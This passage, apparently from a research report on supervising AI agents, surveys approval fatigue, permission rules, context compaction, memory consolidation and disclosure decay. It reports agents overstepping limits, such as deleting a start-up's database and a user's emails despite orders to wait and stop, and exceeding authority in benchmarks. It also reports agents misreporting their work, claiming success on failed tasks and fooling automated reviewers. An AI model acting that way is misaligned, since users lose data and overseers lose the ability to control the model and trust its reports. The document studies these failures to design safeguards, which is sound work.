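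A user who has replaced approval with monitoring may later neglect the monitoring too. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. About 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning.

Some actions are over so quickly that even someone watching has almost no chance to interrupt them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent had access to the live systems during a routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent needed only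 a single call to the cloud provider and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Other harm leaves no visible sign. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported no problems. Password theft may also leave no visible trace, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't make the passwords secret again.

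Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Most were presumably harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer. For the harmful ones, though, s is close to zero. The argument from experience therefore supports dropping confirmations for file edits that someone actually watches and can undo, but not for payments, deleting data without a backup or reading secrets. An operator can supervise these kinds of action differently.

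### One supplier, then every supplier

In the example company, the office manager still gets a request for each new payee. Suppose an update to the payment software adds a "don't ask again" option, and the agent then asks to pay Brightwater Labels £240. The manager ordered the labels herself, so she chooses that option, intending to approve only Brightwater. The software saves a rule that lets the payment tool pay anyone any amount, much as `npm test *` allows any text after `npm test`.

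The office manager gained nothing by choosing the saved rule. The company already lets the agent pay known suppliers without asking, so approving the single payment to Brightwater would have ended the questions about that firm. The saved rule makes a difference only for firms the company has never paid. Two weeks later, one of them sends a forged invoice, and the agent pays it as part of the "weekly supplier run", although the policy still tells it to ask before paying a new payee. The office manager sees no request, and the money has gone by the time she sees the total.

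Relaxing a safeguard is justified only if someone with the authority to do so decides to relax it and understands what that permits. The office manager's decision covered only one supplier.

The relaxation should also be limited to the kinds of cases the evidence covers. Three months of correct payments to small suppliers may be a good reason to stop asking about new payees below £200, but they are little evidence that the agent will handle a £20,000 invoice correctly. Convenient approval options can stay within such limits. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, approval for a session stops the repeated questions without expanding what the agent is allowed to access.

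An end date matters because the conditions that justified the permission can change. The company may replace the model, connect the agent to a larger account or hire a new office manager who never knew why the agent stopped asking for confirmation. If the permission expires after three months, someone has to consider whether the reasons still hold. Otherwise, it continues until somebody remembers to review it.

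The record of a permission should include who agreed to what, when and why. Claude Code can list every permission rule and the settings file it comes from, which makes old rules easier to find, but a rule like `python *` doesn't include the reason it was added. An auditor therefore can't tell whether someone considered the exception carefully or approved it in a hurry.

A developer can meet all four conditions and still switch off every confirmation prompt. She might note in the project log that an agent will run unattended overnight in a disposable copy of the project, with no passwords or network access. The note would also say that she will delete the copy in the morning. She has removed more confirmations than the office manager did, but she has decided what the agent may damage and for how long.

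## How an AI system loses the instruction to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes a screenshot in which she orders the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it keeps running commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent to shut it down.

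A person chooses to grant a standing permission, but Yue had made no such choice. Reports of the damage vary. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails.

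The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thought her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a short summary, and that the summary left out her instruction. She was not certain. Before the incident she had deleted every line she could find telling the agent to "be proactive", and she thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored new orders to stop. If she was right, the weeks of good behaviour were poor evidence that the instruction would work on her real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

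### How compaction works

A language model has no memory of a session beyond the text it receives. At each step the harness sends it the conversation so far, including the user's instructions, the model's earlier replies and the output of its tools. The model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent that reads a few hundred emails can fill the window in one session.

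Harnesses differ in the details, but compaction usually goes like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens and starts compaction when they reach a set level, typically 90 to 95% of the window.
2. It asks a model, often the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. It replaces the old messages with the summary. Many harnesses keep the system message, which holds the operator's fixed instructions, and some keep the latest messages too.
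4. The agent continues from the shortened text.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that compacting conversations of 100,000 tokens produced summaries that were on average 182 times shorter. Longer conversations did not produce much longer summaries, so as a conversation grew, more material had to fit into the same few hundred tokens, leaving less room for a ten-word rule from the start.

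Summaries tend to leave out rules about how to do a task. A summary is meant to let the agent continue, so it covers what the agent has done, what it is doing and what comes next. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary favours information it needs to continue over rules that matter only for continuing correctly. An agent can resume sorting an inbox without knowing that it must not delete anything. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary even described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions.

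The agent can recover much other lost information by listing the inbox again or reopening a file. But a rule the user typed once exists only in the conversation. Once a summary omits the rule, the next summary is based on text without it, so the rule stays lost unless someone repeats it.

Developers who judge compaction by task scores can easily miss the problem, because those scores may not fall. For two of the models that Salle and colleagues tested, scores on long tasks hardly changed when compaction happened more often.

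### Recreating the inbox failure

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and a mock inbox of 460 emails. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent had a working delete tool, so only the instruction kept it from deleting emails. A script played the user, repeatedly telling the agent to keep going but never authorising a deletion. When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it.

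The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, it deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8%). These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases such as "Continue."

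The fall from 30 to 13 is the clearest evidence that the missing rule mattered, since both groups resumed from the same summaries and the same mailbox. The remaining 13 sessions show that the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in view. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

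Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called ConPact to measure how often summaries lose rules in general. They planted 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", in long chats, agent sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them.

Rules stated later in a session were much more likely to survive compaction. In agent sessions, one of the better summarisers kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. People naturally give standing instructions at the start, which was the worst place in this test. Labelling a rule as an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% with the same summariser. Retention was also higher in shorter sessions, reaching about 90% in agent sessions of only 10,000 tokens.

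### What happens when the rule drops out

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, running 1,323 sessions under seven conditions. A typical session began with a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then the user asked for something the rule prohibited. When the models could see the full conversation, none broke a rule. After a single compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

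Chen then checked which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. Those totals include sessions in which Chen deliberately tried to make the summary omit the rule. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. The model also never broke the rule in a long conversation without compaction, so length alone could not explain the failures.

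In another experiment, Chen had one model write the summary and a different one continue the work. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent broke a local company rule, with 15 sessions per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

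Chen's table shows that violations depended on both the summariser and the agent, though more on the summariser. Chen's own conclusion is stronger, that they depend on the summariser and not on the agent. Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. Averaged over the three summarisers, it was 55% with DeepSeek as the agent, 38% with GLM and 29% with Claude. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the agent.

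Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Developers train models to refuse many dangerous requests, and that training remains when the text of a rule disappears. But training can't cover one particular company's rules, such as calling the finance director before changing a supplier's bank details. All three of the example company's rules are local.

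Chen deliberately forced the summaries to be very short, so the 30% is not a forecast for ordinary use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke the rules in 7% of sessions. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. But in a separate test, repeated compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 78% after four rounds.

### Stronger models and real coding sessions

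Larger commercial models also lose rules. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported on a task in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two.

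On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. These differences may explain part of the rise from one lost rule to two, because Claude generally went through fewer compactions per run than the GPT models and so probably contributed few of the later summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, which contained 269 instructions still in force when compaction happened. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in ConPact. The higher figure is probably a better guide to everyday work. ConPact planted its rules among unrelated material and mostly used smaller models, whereas the real instructions usually concerned the work in progress.

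Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Ask before deleting" belongs with the last two groups. If each compaction had a 37% chance of dropping such a rule and nobody repeated it, the rule would have a 25% chance of surviving three.

Something similar could explain why the example company's agent stopped asking before it deleted mail. In the first weeks, the shared inbox was small and the agent finished each session with the rule still in its context. As the company gave it more work, sessions became long enough for compaction, which could remove the rule. The rule returns at the start of each new session, so the agent asks in the morning but deletes without asking by the afternoon. The office manager could be as attentive as ever and still miss the change, because she sees only the requests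 the agent sends.

### When the agent has the rule but stops following it

An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave models a simulated computer fault to investigate and a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns of conversation, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

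The table shows how often one model, Mistral Large 3, followed six of the rules, based on 30 runs at each length.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

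Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Compliance stayed steady for the incident number and fell for bullet points, which fits that conclusion, but the other results fit it less well. Most of the decline comes from two prohibitions, and the ban on "however" held up well. Another model, Qwen 3.5, fell from 60% to 10% compliance with the bullet-point ban, but it also often left out one of the required phrases. Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 runs, and Gamage could not establish why. Only these three models and one other had results for each rule over time.

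Gamage's main explanation is that the policy file receives less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. The conversation may also reinforce some rules. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model another example to follow, while a response without bullet points contains no reminder that they are prohibited. If a bullet point appears, it becomes an example of breaking the rule. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

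Nobody has shown that models stop following a rule about payments or deletions at the same rate as one about bullet points. In Chen's sessions no model broke a company rule that was still in view, but those conversations were much shorter than Gamage's, which reached about 35,000 tokens. If the pattern does carry over, visible good behaviour could mislead a reviewer. The payments agent might keep stating the payee, amount and source in every message, as required, but stop waiting for approval.

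### When a memory keeps the claim but loses its limits

Many agents also have a long-term memory that carries information from one session to the next. The software usually uses a model to condense conversations into short facts, preferences and rules instead of storing them whole, a process called consolidation. A memory can accurately record what someone said but leave out who said it or how far the agent may rely on it.

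Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision directly. In the other, the same content came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. A good memory system should preserve this difference. They tested each of seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations lost the difference at least once. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

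On average, the systems stored 26% of the unauthorised claims. About two thirds of those, or 18% of all the unauthorised claims, ended up with more authority than their source had. Agents given memories with no record of the source took the unauthorised action about half the time.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory consolidation can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement, which an agent then treats as grounds for granting access. The wording of the memory affected agents' decisions more than the source it named. Agents almost never granted access when the information was labeled in memory as "recorded but never verified".

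Suppose the office manager approves one payment to Brightwater Labels, and the payments agent stores "Brightwater payments are approved". The one-off approval would become a standing permission, even though nobody clicked "don't ask again". That permission would carry over into the next session, whereas an instruction lost in compaction returns when the user starts a new one. This example extends the result of Zhan and colleagues to a case they did not measure, since they tested limits that depend on the source of a claim, not on how long an approval lasts.

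After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw apologised and said it had saved a hard rule in memory to get explicit approval before acting. Saving the rule does not guarantee that the system will follow it. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule came from a memory entry in the conversation, almost as much as the 50 points for a rule the user had typed. The saved rule would help if the harness reloaded it after each compaction.

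### Agents that never asked in the first place

A missing confirmation is not necessarily a sign of decay. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed their authority when nobody is trying to trick them. Each of its 648 simulated tasks gives the agent a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds its authority. In one, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs, but the agent can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to write a richer message.

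The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61% of runs. The Llama models overstepped much less often, but they also left many more tasks unfinished. Collecting too much data was the most common kind of overreach for every model, and it peaked between 20 and 50% of the way through a task. Going beyond the requested task, or continuing after it should have ended, peaked between 60 and 80% of the way through.

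Decay is a poor explanation for most of this, because the instructions were meant to read like ordinary requests, without explicit prohibitions, and so the agent usually had no rule to forget. The benchmark also counts "implicit red lines", meaning risky actions that a reasonable professional would confirm first even if nobody had prohibited them. An agent that never asks in such cases has a gap in its design, like the payments agent that could accept a price rise without breaking any of its three rules.

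The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because it partly depends on where the designers placed the temptations. Cao and colleagues also revised many tasks until they reliably tempted agents in trial runs, and describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how common overreach is. A person who checked 20 tasks found a fully workable permitted route in only 14. Across the whole benchmark, though, at least one model finished 86% of the tasks without overstepping, so most shortcuts were avoidable.

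Salle and colleagues found that some agents in their programming tasks began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in view, so losing the rules could not have caused the cheating. They suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

Chen's experiment avoids this ambiguity because the same models obeyed the same rules before compaction and broke them afterwards. In a real deployment, an operator would need to know what text the model had received when it acted. If a rule had been written but was missing from that text, the operator should look at compaction. If the rule was present, the agent either ignored it or was no longer influenced by it. If nobody ever wrote the rule, the operator needs to add one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia,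 2026) proposes that harnesses record which rules each compaction keeps and drops, which would make this check possible.

### Keeping the instruction in view

An operator can often avoid the loss by putting the rule in the system message, if the harness doesn't compact that message. In Chen's comparison, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was kept there. But a person using someone else's product may not control the system message, and many rules come up only during the work.

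For those cases Chen proposes constraint pinning. The harness stores the exact wording of each rule separately and reinserts it after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full conversation. The method works only for rules that someone can state and quote, so it would not help with an implicit red line.

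The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instructions to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The lists captured 90 to 95% of the planted rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. The initial 54% was close to chance, because the test offered two responses, one of which followed the rule.

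The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for a go-ahead, missing about 12% of them. It reads only what the user writes, so it would overlook a rule in a policy document that the agent opens. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor also adds rules but never removes them. If Yue had said "go ahead" after reading the suggestions, her earlier instruction to wait would have stayed on the list. A working product would need a way to retire old rules without treating one approval as permission for everything that follows.

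Shah and Kathrotia also suggest having a model compare every new summary with the list of pinned rules. If a rule is missing, the harness repairs the summary or blocks it before the agent continues.

Long-term memory needs a record of where each claim came from. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message each memory came from and attached a label stating what the memory could authorise. In a full test from conversation to action, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. Better instructions to the model that writes the memories also helped. When the instructions required it to store the claim, 56% of unauthorised claims gained authority. This fell to 10% when they also required it to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement.

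Users can also repeat the rule. In ConPact, repetition made a rule more likely to survive compaction, but most of the benefit came from the first 10 mentions and almost none after 30. For rules that lose their effect while still in the context, Gamage recommends restating them at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on the point at which the models followed the bullet-point rule only half the time. An operator who wants an agent to ask before every payment would need far fewer failures and would have to repeat the rule much more often.

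Pinning, extraction and repetition all put the rule back into the text, but the model still has to follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the instruction to wait. Software that locked the delete tool until a person approved would have prevented those deletions.

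## How disclosures get shorter

A lock on the delete tool can force an agent to ask before it deletes anything, but the person who answers still relies on what the agent tells her. On day 90 the payments agent still announces its payments, so a reader can easily miss that the announcements no longer include the payee and source that the rule requires.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A system can disclose what it is, how far people can trust its advice, what it is about to do, and what it has done. A complete payment notice would cover all four. The table expands the day 1 notice to include them and compares it with the day 90 notice.

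| Subject | Day 1 | Day 90 | Likely first cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is | "AI payments agent. I can pay invoices but not agree prices. Contact: the office manager." | "Accounts" | Its powers and the contact |
| How far to trust it | "I matched the invoice to an order, but can't confirm who owns the bank account." | Nothing | The specific limit |
| What it is about to do | "I will pay Harlow Packaging £1,840 against invoice 2207, emailed on Monday." | "Weekly supplier run, £11,300" | The source, then the payee |
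| What it has done | "I paid Harlow and emailed a receipt. I did not pay invoice 2211, because the total was wrong." | "Supplier run complete" | Failures, side effects and steps not taken |

The last column is a guess based on what a hurried reader would miss least. If sixty invoices in a row have matched an order, mentioning the match again looks like padding. Leaving it out does no harm until an invoice arrives without an order, and then the office manager sees the same short notice as before.

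### Medical disclaimers across model generations

The best-known measurement of shrinking disclosures concerns medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online and 1,500 images, divided equally between mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. They gave each model every item three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so simply telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

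Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, so the choice of models could explain part of the fall. But the rate also fell between models from the same company. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, and Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

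For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The four 2025 models average about 10%, which is still a decline, but a much smaller one.

The researchers ran all these tests in early 2025, sending each question or image on its own. The study therefore shows a change between models and does not show disclaimers fading within a conversation. It also can't show why the disclaimers disappeared. If a developer removed them deliberately, they did not erode, but an operator who upgrades to the new model could still lose the disclosure without deciding to.

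A broader counting rule gives a very different result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) gave four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Reis rated the strongest warning in each answer on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, and the advice was stronger for more urgent cases.

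Grok 3 included no disclaimers in the first study, but in the second, 89% of its answers explicitly told the patient to see a professional. Although the studies used different questions, the most likely explanation is that newer models kept the referral and dropped the disclaimer about themselves.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Of 35,055 answers, 85% recommended a professional, but only 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. Answers to the clinician versions included fewer of both, although the models could not check who was asking.

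Flathers and colleagues see no clear pattern across generations, but their figures for people describing themselves fall within several product lines. The rate dropped from 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 91% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus to 51% for 3.7 Plus, and from 27% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to 1% for K3. Anthropic's models never exceeded 5%, so they had little room to fall.

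Disclaimer rates also depend heavily on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers involving images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% to zero during 2024.

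### Whether the missing disclaimers matter

Disclaimers can help users identify which answers to doubt only if they appear on the risky answers and not on every answer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Evidence on how people respond to disclaimers is mixed. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers had little effect and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a professional.

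*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) gives no support to the idea that warnings disappeared because users no longer needed them. The study examined 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model acting as judge rated about one in five as high-risk, for reasons that included missing warnings and referrals. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder questions to newer models, and no clinician checked the ratings.

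None of these studies measured whether disclaimers fade as a conversation continues. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, come closest with 4,000 three-turn conversations about self-treatment. They conclude that a safe first answer only partly indicates whether later answers will be safe, but they measured unsafe guidance, not disclaimers.

### Whether models say they are AI

Researchers have tested how conversation length affects a different disclosure, telling users they are talking to an AI. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that a model should always disclose this when a user directly asks. In their tests, models often did so under ordinary instructions but much less often when playing a role.

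*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses questions that 784 people wrote or spoke in five languages. The researchers put the direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models' instructions did not mention disclosing or hiding their identity. Text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. For text, the wording of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%).

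Conversation length had no uniform effect on how often models disclosed that they were AI, even though agents can lose a standing instruction as a conversation gets longer. The researchers tested the three best text models and the three best speech models after 0, 5, 10 and 20 turns. Depending on the topic, the same model might disclose more often, less often or equally often after 20 turns. OpenAI's GPT-Audio models did disclose less often as conversations got longer, so an operator that uses them has a reason to test long calls.

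Disclosure therefore does not always fade as a conversation gets longer, at least over 20 turns. Companion chats can run much longer, and this part of the test did not include models that disclosed poorly from the start. The result fits the earlier finding that required phrases can persist in long sessions while prohibitions fade.

Operators' instructions had a much larger effect than length. When given only a role to play, the six models disclosed that they were AI in 52% to 78% of cases. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI", the range fell to 3% to 27%.

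### What closing reports leave out

Most of the evidence on what agents disclose after a task comes from programming, where an agent typically ends with a short report to the developer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

Even a well-chosen set of claims would have left out most of the agent's actions, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Many of the omitted actions were presumably file searches that no developer needs to hear about. The study does not report how many were failures or harmful side effects, which are the omissions that matter most. Only 5.3% of the claims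 in the study concerned something the agent had *not* done.

More worryingly, the paper also found that agents' reports resembled what they had done when they followed their plans, but the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. The comparison used broad types of action, such as reading or writing, so it can't show that any particular report was false.

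In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of the 339 claims they classified from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such problems.

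Agents in other kinds of work also overstate what they have done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database contained no record of one. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks, but only 3% of the telecom tasks. Advani thinks the telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though the tasks also differed in other ways. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' requests, overclaiming was the most common fault, found in 31.4% of assessments. The three judges often disagreed, and all of them identified it in only 12.9% of runs.

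Model developers now monitor overclaiming. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its models on false completion claims and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it has seen in coding.

There is much less evidence that reports get worse with routine. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 22.6% of these episodes, and its share grew over time. But the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common. The count also leaves out every false report that the developer believed. None of these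 studies followed the same agent and user for months to see whether the reports lost detail, so the change from day 1 to day 90 in the payments example is plausible but unmeasured.

### Approving the account instead of the action

Suppose the agent's requests to pay new payees get shorter too, and the office manager receives "Add Ashdown Print to this week's run?" She knows that a colleague ordered some leaflets from Ashdown, so she agrees. The invoice is forged and lists a fraudster's account number, so the payment she approved for Ashdown goes to the fraudster. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't have helped her find the mistake, because the account number wasn't in it. A prompt that shows a command but not its effect causes the same problem.

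A supervisor's approval covers only what she was told. If many payments would fit the same description, she can't tell whether she is approving a safe one or a dangerous one. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) warns that a supervisor who relies on a dishonest report may authorise an unsafe action. An honest report that leaves out the crucial detail can have the same result.

Shortening a request can also give her reason to stop reading sooner, even though each request takes less time. In the earlier calculation, requests that took 10 seconds to read stopped being worth reading after 286 harmless ones. Suppose a shorter version takes 2 seconds but lets her notice 5% of harmful requests instead of 80%. If she still loses an hour for each one she misses, reading is worthwhile only while she thinks that more than 1 request in 90 is harmful, since 2 / (0.05 × 3,600) = 1/90. She reaches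 that point after 88 harmless requests.

Good editing has the opposite effect. If a version of the disclosure that takes 5 seconds to read contains everything the reader needs to notice 80% of harmful requests, reading it remains worthwhile for 574 harmless requests.

Replacing the office manager with an automated reviewer doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer relies on the same account. Advani used five models to judge whether customer service agents had completed their tasks. Given one false claim of success and one true one, the best set-up would have picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' confident closing messages led the models to wrong verdicts, even when Advani gave the models the exact task requirements.

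### The dispute over periodic reminders

A disclosure can be repeated if people stop noticing it or lose sight of it. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require this of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York's law requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day.

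California's law, SB 243, is narrower. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. The three-hour reminder applies only to users the operator knows are minors, and it must also suggest taking a break.

Gausen and colleagues say that people learn to ignore repeated labels in chat windows, and that reminders can spoil role-play the user has chosen. The experiment with phone warnings supports the first point, since students refused far fewer risky apps after three weeks of identical-looking warnings. But those students saw several warnings a day, while someone who talks to an AI companion for two hours each evening would see only the opening notice.

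Reminders might also do harm. A lonely person who confides in a chatbot may already know that it is software, and a reminder during a crisis could make them feel more alone or end a conversation that was helping. This concern is reasonable, but the identity tests can't settle it because they measured what models disclosed, not how users felt.

The main argument for reminders is that disclosure on request protects only people who ask. When the *RealityTest* researchers told participants to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of the responses included a direct question. Direct questions were least common in the dating, social media and scam scenarios, where a false belief could be especially harmful. Even people who ask may not get a true answer if the operator has told the model to hide what it is. A notice displayed by the surrounding software doesn't depend on the user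 asking or the model answering truthfully.

Both sides lack evidence about long-term use. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* called in 2021 for studies of how people's reactions to warnings change over time, and none of the identity tests measures this. For now, the case for a fixed interval is strongest for children and for adults who may lose track of what they are talking to. It is weak for an office manager who uses a payments agent every day and has never mistaken it for a human colleague.

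### When to repeat a disclosure

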